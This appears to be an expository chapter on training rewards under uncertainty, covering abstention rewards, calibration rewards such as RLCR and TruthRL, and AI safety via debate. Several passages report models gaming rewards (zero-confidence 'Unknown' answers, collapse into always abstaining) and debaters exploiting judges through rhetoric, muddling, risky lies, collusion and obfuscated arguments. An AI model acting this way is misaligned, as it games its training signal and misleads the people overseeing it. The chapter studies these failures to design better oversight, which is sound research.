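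More specific rules made Epstein's graders more consistent than letting them abstain did. When graders started from the difficulty set in the rulebook and could adjust the result only within limits, a second run changed 2.9% and 6.1% of outcomes, down from 15.9% and 13.5%. The rulebook leaves graders with less doubt to report, but if a rule is wrong, every grader repeats the same mistake.

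## Right-or-wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

Mathematics problems and factual questions often have a known answer, so a developer can replace the panel of graders with a program that checks the model's answer against it. Reinforcement learning on such questions usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, whether a wrong answer or "I don't know". Some developers instead use an AI model that replies "correct" or "incorrect", but the reward still has only two values.

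### Why the model learns to guess

Suppose a model writes eight replies to one question, of which two are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". If a correct reply earns 1 and any other reply earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training makes each reply more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with that average, so the adjustment is +0.75 for each correct reply and −0.25 for each of the other six. If none of the eight had been correct, every reward would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the question. In both cases a wrong guess is treated the same as "I don't know", so guessing does no worse than abstaining.

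As with the 52-to-48 vote on the two poems, a model can learn about uncertainty from binary labels if training asks it for probabilities. Now suppose one answer to a question has a 52% chance of being right and another has 48%. A model that gives the first answer with probability a, and otherwise the second, can expect a reward of

0.52a + 0.48(1 − a) = 0.48 + 0.04a.

The expected reward is highest at a = 1, so the model should always give the first answer, even if it is only slightly more probable. The reward depends only on which answer the model picked, whereas cross-entropy compares a stated probability with the label.

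In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, and both in another third, so the model often had to guess. Right-or-wrong rewards raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. But when the researchers then asked for its confidence, it nearly always gave 90% or more, and its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

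Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence. The model's error was 0.37. The researchers also fitted a separate classifier to the same model's answers, using cross-entropy and right-or-wrong labels, and its error was 0.07.

Right-or-wrong rewards reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, where it had been 0.53 before training, because accuracy rose while confidence was already close to its maximum. On six unfamiliar tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

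### A separate reward for abstaining

The simplest remedy is to give abstention its own reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the threshold formula, a model should then answer when it is more than 50% sure.

The training used a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention, a right-or-wrong reward scores them equally, so neither becomes more likely. A three-outcome reward, which ranks abstentions between correct answers and errors, gives the abstention a normalized score of +1 and the error −1. If the group instead contains a correct answer and an abstention, the abstention gets −1. The same reward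 can therefore encourage abstention on questions the model can't answer and discourage it on questions it can.

The researchers trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with an AI model marking the answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG when it also received search results:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
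| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Imitating "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

For the third row, the researchers asked the model each training question 256 times and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the model never answered correctly.

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL reduced correct answers by 3.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 20.1. If the two models knew roughly the same things, the extra abstentions were on questions where a guess would have been right only about 15% of the time (3.7 out of 23.8). That is far below the 50% threshold, so TruthRL caused little over-abstention.

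The results on a subset of hard questions are weaker evidence. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of these questions and got the rest wrong, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong. But the subset consists of questions that almost no method could answer, and a model that always abstained would have done even better.

Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining and concluded that 0 is best. A reward of −0.5 lowers the threshold for answering to 25%, and the model trained with it abstained on 15.4% of questions. A reward of +0.5 raises the threshold to 75%, and that model abstained on 33.7%. The neutral reward scored highest on the paper's main measure, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the +0.5 version would score 51.6 and the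 neutral one 49.2, so the best reward depends on how much the developer values an abstention.

### When the model stops answering

Training that rewards abstention can also produce a model that abstains on everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose an error loses 4.5 points, so that the model should answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right. The model gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Answering an easy question gains 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so the best policy is to answer only the easy half.

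But the push to abstain on hard questions is more than seven times as strong as the push to answer easy ones. If the model uses the same confidence signal for both, it may learn to abstain on all of them. Its average reward then rises from about −1.5 to 0, so the training curve shows improvement even though the model has stopped answering questions.

Once the model rarely answers, training does little to make it answer more often. If it answers with probability a, the reward gradient, which tells the algorithm how to change the model, contains the factor a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is one half and about 0.01 when a is 1%. The usual KL penalty, which should pull the model back towards its starting point, contains the same factor, so it weakens too. With a = 1%, about 92% of groups of eight replies contain only abstentions. Every reward in such a group is 0, so the reward gradient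 is also 0. Discarding these groups and sampling new ones doesn't prevent the collapse, because each useful group then requires more replies.

In the analysis by Che and colleagues, the collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The decisions for different questions depend on a shared signal with a limited range. A model that could set its answer rate separately for each question would learn roughly the right threshold.
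- Abstaining is one of the actions the model can take during training.

GRPO can also weaken the penalty for wrong answers, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever penalty the developer chose. When answers are rare, a penalty of 4.5 therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%.

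The researchers observed the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mix of factual questions chosen to meet the first condition. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the probability stayed at 1.000, so training on the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it started answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

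TruthRL did not collapse, and Che and colleagues give two main reasons. Its penalty was already 1, so GRPO's distortion changed nothing. Its training questions, helped by search results, may also have been easy enough that answering all of them did not lose points. The Llama results fit this explanation, since before training the model gave more correct answers than wrong ones, by 5.3 percentage points. But Qwen2.5-7B without search results gave more wrong answers than correct ones on CRAG, by 17.5 percentage points, and after TruthRL it still answered about a third of the questions. It may also matter that the models that collapsed had to choose between answering and refusing with their first token, while TruthRL's models could abstain in free text.

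Free text is not complete protection, though. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that ordinary training with an abstention reward could also leave a language model answering "I don't know" to every mathematics problem. They studied the problem in more detail with a small network in a maze, where reaching the goal earned 1, retreating to a safe square earned c and hitting a wall earned 0. At c = 0.1 the network stopped retreating to the safe square, and at every tested value from 0.3 upwards it soon retreated every time.

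Their repair replaces the expected reward with logarithms:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The gradient of log P(success) equals the ordinary gradient divided by the chance of success. If only 1% of attempts succeed, this makes the push towards success 100 times stronger, which offsets the shrinking of the ordinary gradient when success is rare. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. Since at most 20.9% of answers had been correct, the setting lost at least about 15% of the correct answers.

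The logarithms also change what the ideal model does. If c is 0.8, an ideal model trained with an ordinary reward would never attempt a problem that it solves only 10% of the time. With the logarithmic objective, it would attempt that problem 22% of the time. These extra guesses preserve the learning signal, but most of them are wrong.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers, those below the threshold, only when the model is in use. On the same mix of questions, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer from 47% to about 80%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state and did not test whether the method also works when the model states its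 confidence in words.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues had already trained models to state their confidence in words. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. The total is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one.

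If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when the model reports its confidence honestly (q = p), which leaves p². Because p² grows with p, the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

| Reply | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Expected RLCR reward | Expected reward for calibration only |
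|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, honest | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Best answer, overconfident | 60% | 100% | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Second-best answer, honest | 30% | 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Deliberately wrong answer | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows why the correctness term is essential. Without it, a reply that is certain to be wrong and states zero confidence earns the most reward. When Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that had already reached 63% accuracy, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%. When they applied the reward only to the part of the reply that discussed and stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

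RLCR had almost the same accuracy as right-or-wrong rewards on HotpotQA and was much better calibrated:

| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
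| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the abstention reward, because the researchers told that model never to abstain during the test and then measured its confidence. It had only practised deciding whether it was more or less than 50% sure.

On mathematics, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for right-or-wrong rewards, and accuracy was nearly the same (72.7% and 72.9%). The separate classifier did just as well, so RLCR's advantage on mathematics is that it needs only one model.

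Part of the gain could come from RLCR's instructions to the model to discuss its doubts before stating its confidence. Giving those instructions to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the discussion, the RLCR model's error was only 0.09, so the reward produced most of the improvement.

The incentive to try is very weak on hard questions. With honest reporting, the expected reward is p², where p is the chance of a right answer, so raising p from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. If correctness counts double, the expected reward becomes p² + p, and the same improvement adds 0.11.

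### A threshold in the prompt

When a model states its confidence, someone still has to decide whether that confidence is high enough to accept the answer. Alternatively, the prompt can specify the required confidence, τ, and let the model decide whether to answer. A right answer then earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses τ/(1 − τ). A wrong answer therefore loses 1 point at τ = 0.5 and 9 points at τ = 0.9.

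In an earlier attempt to train a model this way, the model behaved the same whatever threshold it was given. He and colleagues trace this failure to the same division by the standard deviation that distorts the penalty in the collapse. In a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets a push of −2.65 at every threshold. Without the division, the push is −0.9 at a threshold of τ = 0.5 and −7.9 at τ = 0.9, so the model can learn that the threshold in the prompt matters.

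Without the division, questions with high thresholds can dominate training. Multiplying all the rewards for a question by 1 − τ keeps them small without changing the best decision. But when the researchers did this from the start, the model again failed to distinguish between the thresholds, so they began with the full penalties and phased in the scaling.

Qwen3-4B was trained on 30,000 questions, half from mathematics and half from HotpotQA, with random thresholds of up to 0.9. On average across eight benchmarks, raising the requested threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Accuracy at the 0.9 threshold was therefore still about 9 points below the threshold itself.

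As the researchers raised the threshold on AIME in steps of 0.01, wrong answers disappeared much faster than correct ones. A comparison model trained by RLCR stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a developer using it would get the same result from a threshold of 0.82 as from one of 0.88.

Arora and colleagues got a similar effect with words instead of numbers. They trained one model on five instructions, ranging from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". On mathematics, it solved more problems and made fewer errors than an RLCR model with a confidence cutoff. This approach is easier for ordinary users, but they can't tell from the instruction what accuracy to expect.

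### Accuracy costs and unfamiliar questions

TruthRL teaches a model to judge only whether it is more than 50% sure. RLCR teaches it to state its confidence as a number, which a developer can later compare with any threshold. Training with thresholds in the prompt teaches the model to judge whether its confidence exceeds whichever threshold the user names.

He and colleagues score answers at one confidence threshold at a time, while RLCR in effect scores them at every threshold at once. A model with a confidence of 0.6 should answer at every threshold below 0.6 and abstain at every threshold above it. If a right answer earns 1 − τ at threshold τ and a wrong one loses τ, adding up the scores over all thresholds and doubling the total gives 0.84 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one, which are exactly the RLCR rewards for a stated confidence of 0.6.

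None of these methods seems to make a model much worse at answering questions. When models had to answer every question, those trained with RLCR or the abstention reward scored 0.9 points lower on HotpotQA than those trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Training with thresholds in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.8 points in Qwen3-4B and not at all in a 30-billion-parameter model. Most of the loss comes later, when the model withholds answers that would have been correct.

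But small changes to a confidence reward can be very damaging. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several such rewards on Qwen2.5-3B in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table shows accuracy on the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and on DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard |
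|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier score makes the expected reward for an honest report 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. Below that point, a model earns more by replying "Unknown" with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. Tan and colleagues call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. On HotpotQA it occurred mostly on hard questions, as the formula predicts, and it amounts to abstaining when less than 50% or 65% sure, depending on the score. On DeepMath the model abstained even on easy problems, which looks more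 like the collapse that Che and colleagues describe.

A reward can also satisfy Tan and colleagues' conditions and still work badly. Under one of their rewards, a model never gains by deliberately answering wrong, but that reward lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. Their conditions describe the best policy for a given reward, which training may not find. The logarithmic score fails the conditions, but it did little harm when they gave it a small weight. Damani and colleagues also saw only a modest loss with the full logarithmic score on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

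All three approaches still help on unfamiliar questions, though much less reliably. TruthRL's training on factual questions carried over to school mathematics, where Llama's errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose slightly. On MuSiQue, a harder set of factual questions, the trained model without search results answered about a quarter of the questions and got only a third of those right, well short of the 50% its reward requires. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA but averaged 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks.

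Thresholds in the prompt have the same weakness. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the 30-billion-parameter model seems to have been right on only about one in ten of the questions it chose to answer. Its average score was −0.13, better than the −0.31 of a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards but worse than the 0 it would have received by never answering. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such tests come mostly from missing facts, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish questions it can solve from those it can't.

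Fitting probabilities to right-or-wrong labels doesn't solve this either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B with a separate selector, trained with cross-entropy to predict whether the model's answers were correct. The reinforcement learning runs, which used only 504 questions each, showed no consistent gain. On new questions from TriviaQA, the dataset it was trained on, the selector let through more answers than a filter based on the model's own confidence (30.9% of questions instead of 20.2%), and fewer of them were wrong (14.5% instead of 23.0%). On a different set of factual questions, NQ-Open, it beat the filter but scored worse than always abstaining. The researchers had set its probabilities using TriviaQA and did not adjust them for the new questions. Earlier work cited in the paper found that a few labelled examples from outside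 the training data can help.

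## Debate judges who must name a winner

Right-or-wrong rewards work only when the developer can check the answer. For harder questions, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI models argue in front of a human judge, whose verdict becomes the reward for training both models. In the basic version, the judge has to pick a winner even if the debate didn't settle the question.

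### How a verdict becomes a reward

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. One side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the passport question, not weigh every fact about both places.

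The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a model trained to win should learn to be honest, because its opponent earns a reward for exposing false statements. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites early tests of this idea. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted). In another, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

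A judge who knows little can still give good forced verdicts. In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it preferred the true digit to all nine possible lies on 88.9% of images.

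Forced verdicts can also convey doubt on average. Let a win earn 1 point and a loss −1. If the judge names Alice with probability p, she can expect

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

When a judge can't tell who won and flips a fair coin, both debaters have an expected reward of 0. As with preference labels, problems arise when judges break ties in a predictable way, which debaters can learn to exploit.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit, with no option to abstain. One wrote that "there isn't enough evidence to link either porter to the crime", went with a gut feeling, mentioned identifying with one porter's reserved manner, and chose wrongly. Of the 242 written explanations the researchers analysed, 42 expressed uncertainty and 17 gave a hunch or no reason. These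 judges' verdicts would all still count fully in training.

Irving and colleagues planned for unanswerable questions by letting the debaters, rather than the judge, admit ignorance. Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. The judge still names a winner, but the winning answer can be "we can't know". A developer would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but would find it harder to notice a debater who won with a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance. Most experiments with human judges don't test this remedy, because the researchers assign each side an answer to defend.

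### Letting judges abstain

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, let judges abstain rather than name a winner. Professional writers argued for the right and wrong answers to difficult questions about long passages. Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement, which was too short to read a whole passage carefully. They answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant "abstain".

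The bonuses determined how confident a judge had to be before answering paid more, on average, than abstaining. At first, abstaining earned 15 cents, a slightly confident right answer earned 30 and a slightly confident wrong one lost 5. A judge who answered instead of abstaining would end up either 15 cents better off or 20 cents worse off, so the threshold was 20/35, or about 57%. Parrish and colleagues later changed the amounts to 20, 35 and −17 cents, which raised the threshold to about 71%. They describe the thresholds as 60% and 75% because they compared strategies in steps of five percentage points.

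This table shows what happened when the threshold rose. The last column divides the fall in right answers by the fall in wrong ones.

| What judges saw besides the passage | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations, first judgement | 74.8% → 63.3% | 17.1% → 13.7% | 8.0% → 23.0% | 3.4 |
| Quotations, second judgement | 74.8% → 66.7% | 17.5% → 13.7% | 7.7% → 19.6% | 2.1 |
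| Quotations and arguments | 72.8% → 60.6% | 20.4% → 13.3% | 6.8% → 26.1% | 1.7 |
| The same, plus counter-arguments | 72.2% → 64.7% | 20.7% → 13.3% | 7.1% → 22.0% | 1.0 |

When judges saw arguments and counter-arguments, the higher threshold removed 7.5 right answers and 7.4 wrong ones per 100 questions. If a wrong answer loses L times the points a right one earns, the score changes by 7.4L − 7.5. Extra abstention raises the score only if a wrong answer loses at least about as many points as a right one earns. This is the most favourable of the four results for abstention. For judges who saw no arguments, the penalty would have to be two to three times as large.

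Judges who had read both rounds of arguments seem to have abstained on the right questions, since the verdicts they gave up would have been right about half the time, no better than guessing. In the first row, the lost verdicts would have been right about 77% of the time, nearly as often as the judges' other answers, so those abstentions did little to separate hard questions from easy ones. But the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. When abstentions are excluded, neither the arguments nor the incentives significantly affected accuracy.

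The bonuses may not be the main reason abstentions increased. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive or thought their job was to pick an answer. When the researchers changed the bonuses, they also told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often. The judges also had more practice by then, because the change came between rounds. If a developer adds a "can't tell" button without this kind of reassurance, few judges may use it.

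Some of the questions were also debatable, such as those about a story's mood, where both answers could be defended but one was better or more complete. Abstaining on such a question may fairly reflect its ambiguity rather than a gap in the judge's knowledge.

### How much a judge's confidence is worth

A judge can also name a winner and say how sure they are. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities so that they could report low confidence after a confusing or undecidable debate. The paper argues that debate can be useful even if it leaves some questions unsettled, as long as debaters can't make judges confidently wrong.

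Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19. The judges, who held either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease, called each claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after hearing from AI models. In a debate, two models argued opposite sides. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one side and was right half the time.

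The last column below gives the Brier score (lower is better) of an imaginary judge who is right equally often but always states their average accuracy as their confidence.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 0.272 → 0.231 | 0.233 → 0.210 |
| Single adviser | 61.4% → 60.0% | 0.266 → 0.335 | 0.237 → 0.240 |

Debate improved the judges' Brier score by 0.041, but more than half of that would follow from the rise in accuracy alone. Before the debates, the judges' score was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by stating 50% every time. Even afterwards, they would have done better by stating 70% for every claim. Their confidence may still have been informative. They were overconfident, especially when they stated more than 80%, but a developer who has measured the overconfidence on claims with known answers can correct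 for it.

Judges were much more overconfident with the single adviser than with the debates, which is a good argument for letting them hear both sides. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the debates came second, and Rahman and colleagues invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully the first time.

Carro and colleagues found confidence more useful. They ran debates about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, with 507 human participants across all their experiments. After a debate, judges were right 61.3% of the time. Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75.0%, but left 27.6% of the verdicts. Per 100 verdicts, the filter removed about 32 wrong ones and 41 right ones, or about 1.3 right verdicts for each wrong one.

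Weighting votes by confidence avoids discarding any of them. In the same study, a plain majority vote among several judges was right 62.5% of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote was right 65.3%, the highest of all the methods tested on people. But the percentages fit a total of 72 group decisions, in which case the weighted vote got only two more right than the plain one. It was also two ahead before the debates, so this is very weak evidence that the weights helped.

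Forcing a group to agree can hide doubt that separate votes would show. Carro and colleagues tested this on panels of three AI judges, some of which were told to start from a mistaken belief. When the panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. A judge in the minority switched sides 54% of the time when consensus was required and 25% when it wasn't. The mistaken beliefs kept accuracy near 50%, but the drop during discussion came from forcing agreement. A unanimous verdict from AI judges is not good evidence that a question is easy, and the same is true of Epstein's wargame panel, whose members never used their "not sure" option.

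The worst result for confidence came from the detective stories, where judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. But overall accuracy was only about 52%, so most judges may not have learned enough from the debates to know when to be confident. Accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another, where a judge who found the debate convincing would usually have picked the wrong answer.

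Liu and colleagues also tested whether rhetorical tricks could change verdicts. They rewrote one side's speeches to use the opening facts as an anchor, or to add logical fallacies, technical jargon or extra words. The tricks moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. No single trick had a clear effect. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge and pushed none the other way, so average rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for rhetoric that sways judges.

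Discarding low-confidence verdicts might not remove this influence. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of a judge siding with the rewritten speeches, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and came from one of many secondary analyses.

The first speaker also seemed to have an advantage. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every version of each one, so the culprit may simply have been easier to identify in the two stories where that side went first.

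### What an undecided verdict rewards

In training, a "can't tell" option changes what the debaters learn as well as what the judge reports. If an undecided verdict pays both sides equally, a debater who is about to lose can gain by confusing the judge. A forced verdict removes some of this incentive but gives the losing debater a reason to take risks. Irving and colleagues compare this debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which worsens the expected final score but improves the chance of winning, which is all that counts. A losing debater could similarly search for a subtle but valid argument, or tell a lie that might work.

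Suppose Bob is defending a wrong answer. The judge can use one of three rules:

- **Forced verdict:** the side that the judge thinks is more likely to be right gets 1 and the other gets −1.
- **Undecided option:** the same, but both get 0 if the judge puts Bob's chance of being right between 25% and 75%.
- **Graded score:** if the judge gives Bob's answer a probability b, Bob gets 2b − 1 and Alice gets the opposite.

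In the first row of this table, Bob muddles the argument and raises the judge's belief in his answer from 10% to 30%. In the second, the judge's belief starts at 30% and Bob tries a risky lie. The lie has a one-in-five chance of raising that belief to 55%. Otherwise, the judge sees through it and the belief drops to 10%.

| Bob's move | Forced verdict | Undecided option | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
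| Muddling the argument | −1 → −1 | −1 → 0 | −0.8 → −0.4 |
| Risky lie | −1 → −0.6 | 0 → −0.8 | −0.4 → −0.62 |

The undecided option rewards debaters for muddling the debate and punishes them for gambling. The forced verdict rewards gambling and punishes muddle, except when the judge is so lost that they flip a coin, which gives a debater who would otherwise lose an even chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest something like the graded score as a remedy for gambling, though it asks more of the judge. The graded score works in this example, but it also gives Bob some credit for muddle.

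Changing the reward for an undecided verdict doesn't solve the problem. If both debaters lose half a point, Bob still prefers that to losing a whole one, and an honest Alice loses half a point because of the confusion he caused. If both gain half a point, they do better by confusing the judge together than by taking turns to win. Irving and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion when explaining why they don't reward both debaters for seeming honest.

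A developer can instead decide in advance which side loses when the judge is unsure. In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, the writers' bonuses accidentally favoured the wrong side. Writers who defended a wrong answer earned 75 cents when a judge chose it or abstained, so creating doubt paid them as much as winning. Those who defended the right answer earned 20 cents, and only when a judge chose it. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution, which is why Scotland's "not proven" verdict was an acquittal. The equivalent in debate would be to put the burden on whoever makes the argument.

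### Errors that nobody can locate

Judges can also be certain and wrong because a debater has hidden an error. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example about prime numbers. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is actually the product of two different primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. To support her claim, Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims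 is false. Bob knows this but can't tell which one, so he has to guess.

Whichever range Bob challenges, Alice divides it into ten again. If Bob is guessing, he has about a one-in-1,000 chance of picking the false claim in all three rounds. If he misses it even once, the judge checks a small range, finds no factor in it and rules for Alice. Letting judges answer "can't tell" would not help, because the last claim really is true and the judge has no reason to abstain. The uncertainty is about where the error lies, and the judge never sees that part of the argument.

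Prover-estimator debate lets Bob express this uncertainty as probabilities. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob states how likely he thinks the claim is to be true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right, and then divides the claim into smaller ones.
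3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. The protocol draws random answers from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the larger claim. Alice scores if Bob's two sets of estimates disagree in the direction she named.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2 until the claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

Apart from a multiplier for each round, Alice's reward is

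s × (outcome − Bob's estimate),

where s is 1 if she says "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.

In the prime number example, Bob can say that each of the ten claims has a 90% chance of being true, but that there is no chance of all ten being true. This is exactly what he knows. It is also consistent with his initial estimate that the number is certainly not prime, so Alice gains nothing from the first comparison. If she then picks a range at random, says "too low" and goes straight to the human, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her expected reward is

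0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also earns Alice 0 on average. To earn more, she would have to know better than Bob which claims are true. If neither can find the error, Bob wins, so the burden of proof is on Alice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, on average over many questions, without needing vastly more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a ρε chance, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

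An argument that needs all ten of its steps to be true has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step could make it certain that one of them is wrong. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority.

The method rejects some true claims. If every argument Alice can find for a true answer depends on many delicate steps, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish her from someone hiding an error. This is over-abstention, since the safe default replaces a correct answer. Stability only affects whether true claims can win, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

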